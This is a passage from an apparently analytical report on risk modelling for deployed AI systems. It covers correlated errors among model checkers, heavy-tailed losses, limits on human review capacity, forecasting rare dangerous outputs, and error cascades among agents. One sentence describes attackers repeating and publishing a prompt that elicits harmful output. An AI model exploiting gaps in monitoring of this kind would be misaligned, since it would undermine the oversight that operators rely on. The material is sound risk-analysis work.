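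Eckhardt and Lee's theory would attribute the correlation to hard inputs. Kohli tested a version of this explanation by grouping the sentence pairs by how much the human labellers disagreed. This accounted for only 7% of the gap in the main test, or 14% with finer groups. The result is compatible with the theory, because θ is the difficulty for the checkers themselves, and language models may find different inputs hard than people do. But it means that an operator cannot find the models' shared weaknesses by looking for cases on which people disagree. It also suggests that a person and a model may make a better pair of checkers than two models. Kohli estimates that ten human labels provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, but leaves open whether mixed panels would do as well.

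Although the panel has two effective votes, all nine models were wrong on only 5.1% of the pairs, or 51 pairs, whereas two independent models with the panel's average error rate would both be wrong on about 11%. The panel is therefore more useful for detecting doubtful cases than for settling them. On 29 of the 51 pairs, all nine gave the same wrong label, so nothing would have alerted an operator. But at least one model dissented on 251 of the 280 pairs that the majority got wrong. An operator who sent every disagreement to a reliable human would catch 90% of the panel's errors, but would have to send 68% of all pairs.

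Whether a vote seems useful also depends on what it is compared with. Kohli cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues that found panels of smaller, varied models graded answers better than a single large model on six datasets. Kohli instead compares the vote with the panel's best member, which an operator can identify only with a reliable set of correct answers.

A test of legal knowledge shows the same difference. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 90.5%. The models' most common answer was correct on 84.3% of questions, a higher score than eleven of them achieved individually. If models with these accuracy rates had erred independently, a majority would have been right on about 98% of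 questions.

All fifteen models were right on the same 95 questions, compared with about three expected if their errors were independent. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer could not be identified by vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Here too, similar accuracy mattered more than a shared developer to how alike two models' answers were. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

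### From benchmarks to damaging errors

Multiple-choice questions make agreement more likely, because a model that doesn't know the answer still has to pick one of a few options, and test writers try to make the wrong ones tempting. The comparison with random choice corrects for the number of options but not for how tempting they are. In open-ended work, wrong answers could differ in many more ways, but they may still be similar in practice. Kohli cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues that found strikingly similar outputs from different models on open-ended tasks.

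Some apparent errors are faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Of the ten hardest questions on the Colombian test, two required a document that the models did not have, one concerned a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

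Faulty answer keys could also partly explain the finding that accurate models share more errors. Suppose 3% of the official answers are wrong, and two models each get 95% of questions right, with independent errors. On 2.7% of all questions, both models would give the true answer and the test would count a shared mistake. The official answer would be right and both models wrong on only about 0.24% of all questions. If each model were right only 60% of the time, these figures would be 1.1% and 15.5%, and the faulty keys would hardly matter.

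Bad labels are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Bradley describes questions like those seven as exceptional, and bad labels cannot plausibly account for identical answers on a fifth of the Helm questions. Ambiguous cases do not explain Kohli's result either. The nine models still had only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 pairs for which at least 80% of people chose the same label.

A correlation measured on difficult tests may not apply to rare errors. Kohli's models were wrong on about a third of items, while a deployed system may err in 0.1% of outputs. If the error correlation stayed at 0.39, a second model would also fail on about 39% of the outputs the first got wrong. If the latent correlation in Vasicek's threshold model instead stayed at about 0.59, the value that matches Kohli's figures, the second model would fail on about 9% of them. Both figures are far above the 0.1% expected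 under independence, but they differ by a factor of four, and the benchmark results cannot show which is closer to the true rate.

Testing for independence at the lower error rate would take far more data, because two independent models that each err in 0.1% of outputs would both fail only once in a million outputs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

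The share of errors a second checker removes can also overstate the share of damage it prevents. In the example with 1% hard inputs, a second checker reduces the failure rate from 1% to 0.25%, removing about 75% of the errors. If errors on hard inputs cost ten times as much as other errors, the checker prevents only about 55% of the damage, because nearly all the remaining errors are expensive ones.

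## Losses dominated by a few very large events

In most of the examples so far, errors of the same kind cost the same amount. In practice, one wrong answer may cost a customer $5 while another leads to a lawsuit over millions of dollars. When losses vary this much, a few of the largest can make up most of the total, and the average of past losses may be a poor guide to future ones. Statisticians call loss distributions like this heavy-tailed.

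### The Pareto distribution

The standard model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, the probability that a loss L exceeds some level x (at or above m) is

P(L > x) = (m/x)^α.

The tail index, α, determines how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. At α = 2, a loss ten times as large is a hundred times as rare, while at α = 1 it is only ten times as rare. If α is above 1, the average loss is αm ÷ (α − 1), where m is the smallest loss, and the largest fraction q of losses accounts for a share q^(1 − 1/α) of the expected total. The following figures assume that m is $1,000.

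| Tail index α | Median loss | Average loss | Level that one loss in 1,000 exceeds | Share of total from the largest 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | $1,260 | $1,500 | $10,000 | 5% |
| 2 | $1,414 | $2,000 | $31,600 | 10% |
| 1.5 | $1,587 | $3,000 | $100,000 | 22% |
| 1.1 | $1,878 | $11,000 | $534,000 | 66% |
| 0.8 | $2,378 | infinite | $5.6 million | undefined |

The median loss is similar in every row, so an operator who looks only at ordinary errors can't tell these cases apart.

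When a heavy-tailed total is extremely large, one event usually accounts for most of it. For two independent losses with α equal to 1.5, the chance that at least one exceeds $1 million is about one in 16,000, while the chance that both exceed $500,000 is one in 125 million. By contrast, if two independent quantities follow a bell curve and their sum is eight standard deviations of a single quantity above average, it is far more likely that both are about four above than that one is eight above. The bad days in earlier examples had thousands of errors, but with a heavy tail a single error can cause a bad day.

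For the same reason, a short record of losses usually understates the average. At α = 1.1, the largest 0.1% of losses contribute 53% of the average. A log of 1,000 losses has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and a log without any typically has an average less than half the true figure. More data helps only slowly. A log of 100,000 losses has the same 37% chance of missing the largest 0.001%, which contribute 35% of the average. The rare logs that contain an enormous loss overstate the average, so the errors cancel out only across many logs.

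At α = 1, losses between $10,000 and $100,000 are ten times as large as those between $1,000 and $10,000 but ten times as rare, so both ranges contribute the same amount to the average. Each further tenfold range adds that amount again, without limit, so the average is infinite. At α = 0.8, each range adds 58% more than the one before. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) points out that when the true average is infinite, the sample average never converges as the sample grows. At α = 0.8, collecting ten times as many losses raises the typical sample average by about 78%.

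Loss distributions with an infinite mean can arise from simple processes. If U is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, then 1/U follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1. A fault whose damage grows until someone detects it can also produce a heavy tail. The world contains a finite amount of money, so no actual loss has an infinite mean, but Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the available data better than finite-mean ones.

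### When volume and damage are both heavy-tailed

Dependence between two heavy-tailed factors can turn a finite expected loss into an infinite one. Suppose the error rate is constant, and that volume N and damage per error L each follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.5. Each has an average of 3. If they are independent, the average of N × L is 3 × 3 = 9.

If they move in lockstep, so that N always equals L, the product is L². This exceeds x whenever L exceeds √x, so

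P(NL > x) = (1/√x)^1.5 = x^(−0.75).

The product therefore has a tail index of 0.75 and an infinite average, although neither factor has changed. Adding the covariance cannot correct the product formula, because the covariance is infinite too.

A weaker link can also make the average infinite. If damage per error (L) rises only with the square root of volume (N), their product is N^1.5, which has a tail index of exactly 1 and an infinite average. The average is also infinite if N and L move in lockstep on 1% of days and are independent on the rest.

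The chance that N × L exceeds 1,000 is about one in 2,800 if the factors are independent and one in 178 if they move in lockstep. N × L is about 1,500 times as likely to exceed one million if the factors move in lockstep as it is if they are independent.

Breiman's lemma describes what happens when only one factor has a heavy tail. *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) gives the conditions: R has a tail index of α, Z is independent of R and never negative, and the average of Z raised to some power slightly above α is finite. For large x, the lemma gives

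P(RZ > x) ≈ E[Z^α] × P(R > x).

The product of volume and damage keeps the tail index of the heavier-tailed factor, and the other factor only scales the probability of very large losses. Suppose damage has a tail index α of 1.5, and volume N is 1 or 4 with equal probability, independently of damage. The average of N^1.5 is (1 + 8) ÷ 2, or 4.5, so very large losses are 4.5 times as likely as they would be with a volume of 1. Using the average volume of 2.5 instead would give 2.5^1.5, or about 3.95, which is 12% too low.

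The lemma does not cover two independent Pareto factors with the same α, because the required average of N^α is infinite. *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup* (2011) includes a theorem showing that their product still has tail index α. In the example above, P(NL > x) is x^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 ln x). The logarithm makes large losses more likely but grows too slowly to make the average loss infinite, so independent factors cannot produce the infinite average in the lockstep example.

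The error rate p cannot make the average loss infinite either, because it never exceeds 100%, but it can considerably change the chance of a large loss. Suppose N × L follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5. With a constant error rate of 0.1%, a very large loss is only 0.001^1.5 times, or about one 32,000th, as likely as it would be if every output were wrong. But if every output is wrong on exactly the days when N × L is largest, a very large loss is as likely as if every output were always wrong. Those days may be so rare that the average error rate is still 0.1%.

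### When spreading losses increases risk

Insurers pool independent losses because the average of many is usually more predictable than any one of them. Pooling can fail to have this effect when losses have an infinite mean, as banks' operational losses often appear to. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) describes a "one loss causes ruin problem", in which a single loss is large enough to use up a bank's capital. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) adds that if losses in one business line have an infinite mean, so do the bank's total losses, even if every other line has a finite mean.

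Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022) prove a stronger result in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*. Suppose several companies face independent Pareto losses with the same α of 1 or less, and agree to share them all. For any amount above the minimum loss, sharing raises the probability that each company pays more than that amount.

When companies pool their losses, each company pays for losses more often but pays only part of each. Suppose ten companies share their losses equally and α is 0.8. For one loss to cost a company more than $1 million, the loss now has to exceed $10 million, which is 16% as likely as exceeding $1 million. But any of the ten companies could have such a loss, so the overall chance is about 1.6 times as high as it would be without pooling. At α = 1.5, pooling instead reduces that chance by about two-thirds.

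If the average loss is finite, pooling cannot raise a company's chance of paying more than a given amount for every choice of amount. That would raise its average payment, but equal sharing of identically distributed losses leaves the average unchanged. This contradiction does not arise when the average is infinite.

The theorem also covers losses that occur only after a rare trigger, which more closely resemble catastrophes, and the triggers may be shared or separate. It does not cover arbitrary positive dependence between the sizes of the losses. If all ten companies always had identical losses, pooling would not change what each one pays. Identical losses can therefore be less risky than independent ones when the mean is infinite, as *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) points out.

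Whether splitting work between two AI models makes a very large loss less likely depends on the tail index α. If the models fail independently and each fault does half as much damage as before, a very large loss becomes about 29% less likely at α = 1.5 but about 15% more likely at α = 0.8. The calculation assumes that halving the volume only halves the damage, so splitting the work could still be worthwhile at α = 0.8 if it gives staff time to stop a fault.

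The theorem holds only in part when losses are capped. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) shows that, at any given probability level, pooling still raises value at risk if the caps are high enough. With α = 0.8 and a smallest loss of $1,000, a company on its own has a 1% chance of losing more than $316,000. If ten companies pool losses capped at $100 million each, that chance rises to at least 1.6%. If the cap is $1 million instead, no single loss adds more than $100,000 to a company's share. Several very large losses would have to coincide to bring the share above $316,000, so pooling makes a loss that large less likely.

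In such cases, pooling can increase value at risk. But it never increases expected shortfall once a cap, however high, makes the average loss finite. A company that sets its reserves by value at risk might therefore refuse to join a pool that would reduce its average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

### Tail indices for cyber and operational losses

The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less, and analysts estimate α from the largest observed losses. Many papers instead report the shape parameter ξ, which is 1/α, so an infinite mean corresponds to a ξ of 1 or more. Others report the exponent of the probability density, which is α + 1. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), an analysis of cybercrime complaints, gives a "tail index" of 0.81. This is ξ, so α is about 1.2, which implies a finite mean. Mistaking 0.81 for α would lead to the opposite conclusion.

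Other estimates for cyber losses are lower. Chen and Wang cite two studies, from 2019 and 2020, that put α between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examines losses from 2008 to 2020 by type of incident. The average loss from the 719 malicious data breaches in its sample is 47 times the median. The estimated tail index varies widely by type of incident and by company, and some estimates imply an infinite mean.

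The best-known estimates for banks' operational losses come from Moscadelli's 2004 analysis of about 47,000 losses at 89 banks. His values of α for eight business lines range from 0.7 to 1.2, and six are below 1. Chen and Wang count two of the six as significantly below 1 at the 95% level, while Cirillo and Taleb count three. Ballesteros Gómez and colleagues give a wider range for operational losses in general, with ξ typically between 0.3 and 1.5, or α between about 0.7 and 3.3.

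A single estimate can also be very uncertain. Moscadelli's estimate of ξ for asset management, the line with the lightest tail, is 0.85, based on the 107 largest of 1,109 losses. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.18, so the 95% interval for α = 1/ξ runs from roughly 0.8 to 2. The mean is infinite when α is at most 1, so the data do not rule out an infinite mean even for this line.

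In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) estimate the tail for cyber events that hit several organisations at once. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024. A manual check of 600 claims found four mislabelled. Events ten times as large were five to seven times as rare, which corresponds to an α of about 0.70 to 0.85. Henderson and colleagues expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data about once every 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

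These figures measure size by the number of victims (weighted for the number of claims in each year), because insurance deductibles and limits hide the full losses. The tail index for losses is the same only if damage per victim does not change systematically with the number of victims. If α is 0.8 for victims and damage per victim is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, the tail index for total damage is 1.6, so the mean is finite. If damage per victim rises with the number of victims instead, total damage has a heavier tail than the number of victims. Henderson and colleagues show that the link between victims and losses is loose. The three events with the most victims were all known catastrophes, but a fourth catastrophe, at the software company CDK Global, ranked seventh by number of victims.

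Fits of this kind also depend on where the analyst decides the tail begins. The Hill estimator, a standard method, estimates α by averaging the logarithms of the ratios of losses above a threshold to that threshold, then taking the reciprocal. Chen and Wang suggest, as a rough guide, using the largest 1% to 5% of the data and looking for a range of thresholds over which the estimate is stable. Firefighting costs for wildfires in Alberta, Canada, have such a range, with α at about 0.85, but some other datasets do not.

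A lognormal distribution always has a finite mean, but with a standard deviation of 2.5 on the logarithmic scale, a large sample would give a Hill estimate of 0.96 from the top 5% of losses, 1.18 from the top 1% and 1.44 from the top 0.1%. Because an estimate below 1 implies an infinite mean, an analyst could conclude that the mean is infinite or finite depending on which threshold they chose within the recommended range. Henderson and colleagues choose the threshold with a formal test and compare the Pareto model with alternatives, which is more reliable than judging by eye. But their test shows only that a Pareto tail is plausible, and data up to a certain size cannot establish that the same pattern holds for losses a hundred times larger.

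Selective reporting can also bias the estimates. Suppose losses ten times as large are 1.6 times as likely to become public. An α of 1.1 would then appear as about 0.9 in the public record, making a finite mean look infinite. This distortion stops once losses are large enough that all of them become public. Insurance data can have the opposite bias, because policy limits cut off the largest losses. Cirillo and Taleb argue that imprecise or missing data have little effect on the estimate of ξ as long as the largest losses are accurate, but those are the losses that reporting and policy limits are most likely to affect.

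Nobody appears to have published a tail fit for losses from AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says only that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" as people use the agents for more consequential work. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), another proposal for insuring AI agents, uses documented losses from software failures, ransomware and similar events only to check that the severities in its scenarios are plausible, not to estimate claim rates for AI agents.

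Public records of AI incidents may also omit the kinds of loss that matter for the tail. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) reports a search of financial regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors since 2010 attributable to AI-driven systems, none of which appeared in four prominent AI incident databases. The researchers then trained a generator on the 20 cases to produce 2,999 synthetic records. These may help to test software, but they contain no new evidence about losses larger than those in the original 20.

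Without data, modellers have to choose the tail themselves. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests starting from a distribution for comparable conventional machinery and, with a small probability ε, drawing from a heavy-tailed one instead. Experts would choose both ε and the tail's shape. Suppose an ordinary error costs $10, and one error in 1,000 is extreme, with a Pareto loss of at least $1,000 and shape parameter α. The average loss per error is then about $13 if α is 1.5 and about $21 if α is 1.1. At α = 0.8 the average is infinite, and would be even if only one error in a billion were extreme, so making ε small does not compensate for a poor choice of α.

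### How far a cap helps

Cirillo and Taleb object to infinite-mean models because no company can lose more than it is worth. For a bank worth $10 billion, a loss of $15 billion has the same effect as one of $10 billion. They therefore recommend estimating the tail as usual and then adjusting it so that losses can't exceed an upper limit, which makes every average finite.

How much this helps depends on α. With a smallest loss of $1,000, and with every loss above the cap counted as equal to the cap, the average loss is:

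| Tail index α | Cap of $1 million | Cap of $1 billion | Cap of $1 trillion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | $2,937 | $2,998 | $3,000 |
| 1.1 | $5,988 | $8,488 | $9,741 |
| 0.8 | $15,905 | $75,245 | $311,479 |
| 0.7 | $24,144 | $207,986 | $1,668,291 |

At α = 1.5, the cap hardly affects the expected loss. At α = 0.8, raising the cap from $1 million to $1 trillion multiplies the expected loss by about 20. With a $1 billion cap, changing α from 0.8 to 0.7 nearly triples the expected loss, although few datasets could distinguish those two values.

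In the lockstep example, capping N × L at c gives an average of 4c^0.25 − 3. The cap would have to be as low as 81 to undo the effect of dependence and bring the average down to the independent value of 9. A cap of 10,000 gives an average of 37, and a cap of 100 million gives 397.

Cirillo and Taleb find that moderate changes in the cap do not change their results much. Using Moscadelli's figures for corporate finance, they calculate that halving the cap from 100 billion to 50 billion lowers the 99% expected shortfall by 13% and barely changes the 99% value at risk. An analyst who knows the cap to within a factor of two therefore gets a usable answer if α is right.

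Even with a cap, the average is hard to estimate from past losses. Cirillo and Taleb drew 1,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8 that ran from 100 to 100 million. The sample average was 3,516, about 59% of the true average of 5,940. More than a third of such samples would contain no loss above about 560,000, and those samples would average only about 1,850. With a $1 billion cap and α = 0.8, as in the table, losses of more than $100 million contribute about half of the expected loss, but only one loss in 10,000 is that large. An operator that has recorded 1,000 losses has a 90% chance of never having seen one.

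This agrees with a more general result in *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017), which finds that a sample of size n cannot reliably determine expected shortfall for probabilities much below 1/n. Regulators and insurers often need estimates well beyond that limit. Ballesteros Gómez and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that estimating banks' capital at the 99.9% level can require extrapolating to losses a hundred times the largest on record.

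The choice of cap also depends on whose losses the estimate covers. A company's value is a reasonable cap on what its owners can lose. Cirillo and Taleb say they exclude further losses that spread through the financial system. If a company worth $1 billion deploys a system that could do $1 trillion of damage, at α = 0.8 the company's expected loss per event is about $75,000, which is about a quarter of the expected damage to everyone (about $311,000).

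## Feedback between output volume and errors

In the examples so far, busy days and high error rates coincided because something else caused both. Output volume can also change the number of errors directly. Extra outputs can exceed what reviewers can check, involve unusual inputs, pass errors on to later outputs or help a fault spread before anyone finds it. But more use can also reduce errors by exposing faults sooner.

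### Review capacity

Many operators have people check a system's outputs before they take effect. Suppose that 1% of outputs are wrong, and that reviewers can check 10,000 outputs a day and catch 90% of the errors in them. If the system produces 10,000 outputs a day, it makes 100 errors and 10 escape. If it produces 20,000 a day, 10 errors escape from the half that reviewers check and 100 from the half they don't, so doubling the volume multiplies the escaped errors by eleven.

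If reviewers can check C outputs and catch a share c of the errors in them, the number of escaped errors is

p × [N − c × min(N, C)].

| Outputs a day | Errors made | Errors that escape | Error rate after review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5,000 | 50 | 5 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.10% |
| 15,000 | 150 | 60 | 0.40% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 110 | 0.55% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 910 | 0.91% |

The model's own error rate is 1% in every row. But an operator who ran a small trial with full review would measure an escaped-error rate of 0.1%, and so would expect 100 escaped errors at a volume of 100,000, when there would be 910.

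Swings in volume have a similar effect. If half of all days bring 5,000 outputs and half bring 15,000, the average volume equals the reviewers' capacity, but an average of 32.5 errors escape per day instead of 10. If busy and quiet days alternate and outputs can wait a day, the reviewers catch up and the average returns to 10. Waiting doesn't help when volume is permanently above capacity, because the backlog keeps growing.

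Reviewers can also work faster or choose what to check. At 20,000 outputs, spending half as long on each output lets fewer errors escape than leaving half the outputs unchecked, as long as reviewers still catch more than 45% of errors. If they caught 70%, 60 errors would escape. If they could instead identify and check the riskier half of the outputs, and that half contained 80% of the errors, 56 would escape.

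The most detailed evidence comes from software development. Programmers submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged.

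By the end of the study, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many on average. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Combined with the growth in pull requests, this means the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

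He and colleagues found no sign of the decline in code quality that the simple capacity model would predict. Under that model, if human reviewers caught 90% of errors and automated review caught none, the drop in human coverage would nearly double the share of errors that escape. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes instead fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging a change written with AI. The company still merged 85% of pull requests, compared with 91% before, although the merge rate is weak evidence of quality when review has become more lenient.

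Automated review may have caught many of the errors, or the changes people stopped reviewing may have been mainly the safest ones. The measures may also be too coarse. They miss service failures, unnoticed defects and code that has become harder to maintain, and He and colleagues say they cannot rule out that quality suffered. Even if the same share of errors escaped, 3.1 times as many changes would let through 3.1 times as many errors.

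Other studies find that human review is often thin, but not always because of AI:

- *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular public repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, although maintainers may have looked at some of them without leaving a comment.
- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes in open-source AI projects, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI-written code.
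- *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no support for the idea that using AI to review code removes the difficulty of handling more of it. Its interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to check.

The share of errors that reviewers catch may also depend on how often they see one. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target missed it more often when targets were rare. If the same is true of people who check AI outputs, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves. Suppose the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and the share caught falls from 90% to 70%. The number of errors that escape review in 10,000 outputs then falls from 10 to 3. It would have fallen to 1 if reviewers still caught 90%.

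An automated check before the human one could have the same effect. If it removed 80% of errors, reviewers would see 20 errors in 10,000 outputs instead of 100. If they caught 60% of those instead of 90%, 8 errors would escape, hardly fewer than the 10 that would escape without the automated check. These catch rates are invented, and searching an image is a different task from reading code or a legal draft, so the size of the effect has to be measured for each kind of review.

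### Rare inputs

A system's average error rate can stay the same while its worst failures become more serious. If one output in a million is dangerous, a test of 1,000 outputs has a 0.1% chance of including a dangerous one, but a service that produces a million outputs a day has a 63% chance of producing at least one each day.

Inputs also differ in how likely they are to cause a failure. Let Q(n) be the threshold such that only one input in n has a failure probability above it. Q(n) is roughly the highest failure probability among the inputs a system receives in n uses, so it rises with volume even if new inputs are no harder on average than old ones.

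Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict Q(n) for volumes much larger than a test set. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows a certain behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This probability can be positive for a query that the model refuses almost every time. They convert each probability q into a score, −ln(−ln q), and take the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the top end. Extending that line to larger volumes gives

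−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−k),

where A and k come from the fitted line.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln Q(n) by 0.75. The formula predicts a worst failure probability of about 0.6% in 10,000 queries, 2% in 100,000 and 5% in a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

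Across all the settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. In a smaller, more realistic test that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

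The tests extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would require six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger volumes, but they did not test this because generating that many queries would cost too much.

They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, but growth often brings different users with different requests, which can raise the average error rate as well as the worst case. If a service's first million queries have an error rate of 0.1% and its next million come from new customers with a rate of 0.3%, doubling the volume quadruples the errors from 1,000 to 4,000.

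Attackers can increase the risk from the worst query by repeating it. Someone who finds a prompt that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. If they publish the prompt, a query that used to appear once in 100,000 uses may appear thousands of times a day and raise the average error rate too.

### Errors that cause further errors

An AI system often reads text or code that it or another system produced earlier, so one wrong output can lead to others. The branching ratio, R, is the average number of further errors that one error directly causes. One original error causes R errors on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

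1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R).

The number of errors that each error directly causes also varies. If it follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, the total number of errors that one initial error leads to, including itself, has a variance of R ÷ (1 − R)³, and a share e^(−R) of errors cause no others.

| Branching ratio R | Average total errors | Standard deviation | Errors that cause no others |
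|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 995 | 37% |

At R = 0.9, two errors in five cause no others, but about 1.7% lead to a total of more than 100. Many chains end immediately whatever the value of R, so a short record may not be enough to tell whether R is 0.8 or 0.95, although the average total is four times as large at 0.95. When R is uncertain, averaging the expected totals for its possible values gives a higher figure than calculating the total from the average R. If R is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.98, the expected total is 27.5, the average of 5 and 50, whereas using the average R of 0.89 gives about 9.

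Higher volume raises R directly when more outputs draw on each earlier one. If five later outputs read each output and each has a 10% chance of copying an error, R is 0.5 and one original error leads to two errors in total. If nine outputs read it, R is 0.9 and the total is ten. An 80% increase in reuse therefore multiplies the number of errors per original error by five.

The product formula needs correcting for this feedback only if the error rate excludes errors caused by other errors. An error rate measured on a test set with correct inputs includes only original errors, so the expected loss is N × p × L ÷ (1 − R). An error rate from production logs already includes the errors that other errors caused, so dividing it by 1 − R would count them twice.

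At R = 1, every chain still ends, but the average total is infinite. For large k, the probability that the total exceeds k is about 0.8 ÷ √k, which gives a tail index of 0.5. Roughly 8% of original errors therefore lead to more than 100 errors, and 0.8% lead to more than 10,000. When R is above 1, a chain may never end by itself. If the number of further errors each error causes follows a Poisson distribution, the chance of this is 18% at R = 1.1 and 80% at R = 2. In practice, such a chain stops when it runs out of outputs to affect or someone intervenes.

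Hawkes processes add timing to this model. Errors occur at a background rate μ, and each one raises the rate of later errors by an amount η, which then fades at a rate κ. At time t the rate is

λ(t) = μ + Σ η × e^(−κ(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier errors and tᵢ is the time of each. One error directly causes η ÷ κ others on average, so this quotient is the branching ratio, and the long-run rate is μ ÷ (1 − R). Suppose that a system makes 10 original errors a day, and that each raises the rate by 0.45 a day, an effect that fades at 50% a day. R is then 0.9 and the system makes 100 errors a day on average. Over a year, the standard deviation of the total is about 1,900 errors, compared with 190 for independent errors at the same average rate.

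Ballesteros Gómez and colleagues use a yearly version in their simulation of banks' operational losses. In their example, a widely discovered fraud can lead to more recorded losses in later years as investigations widen and others copy it. The branching ratio in their formula is η × e^(−κ) ÷ (1 − e^(−κ)). If the effect halves every year, this ratio equals η, and a value of 0.3 raises the long-run number of losses by 43%.

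Errors can cluster because one error causes another, or because a faulty update keeps producing them while it stays in place. Removing the update stops all the errors it causes, while correcting one error in a chain prevents only those that would have followed from it. To tell the two causes apart, an operator has to trace the source of the information in each wrong output.

With several groups of agents, the branching ratio depends on the links between groups as well as within them. Suppose an error in either of two groups causes, on average, 0.5 further errors in its own group and 0.4 in the other. One error then leads to an average total of ten, including the original, or two if the operator cuts the links between the groups. Nagaraj and Lee derive a general condition of this kind for fleets of AI agents, in which the largest eigenvalue of the table of links replaces R. They point out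 that agents can also spread a problem by persuading one another, so separating their technical systems may not be enough to contain it.

### Error amplification between AI agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors grew 17.2-fold when AI agents worked separately and the system merely combined their results, and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked the others' work. The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, task and way of organising the agents.

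Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate these figures from records of the agents' work to measure the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. They also compare how often groups and single agents fail at the task itself, and that ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The ratio of failure rates, calculated from their average success rates, is 1.18 for separate agents and close to 1 for the other arrangements.

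A bound confirms that 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that each do one part of a task, which fails if any part is wrong. If each agent fails as often as a single agent would, the group fails at most n times as often. The main experiments used at most four agents, so the ratio could not have exceeded four. The figure cannot be converted into a branching ratio either. Setting 1 ÷ (1 − R) equal to 17.2 would give R = 0.94, but the separate agents never exchanged messages, so they could not have passed errors to one another.

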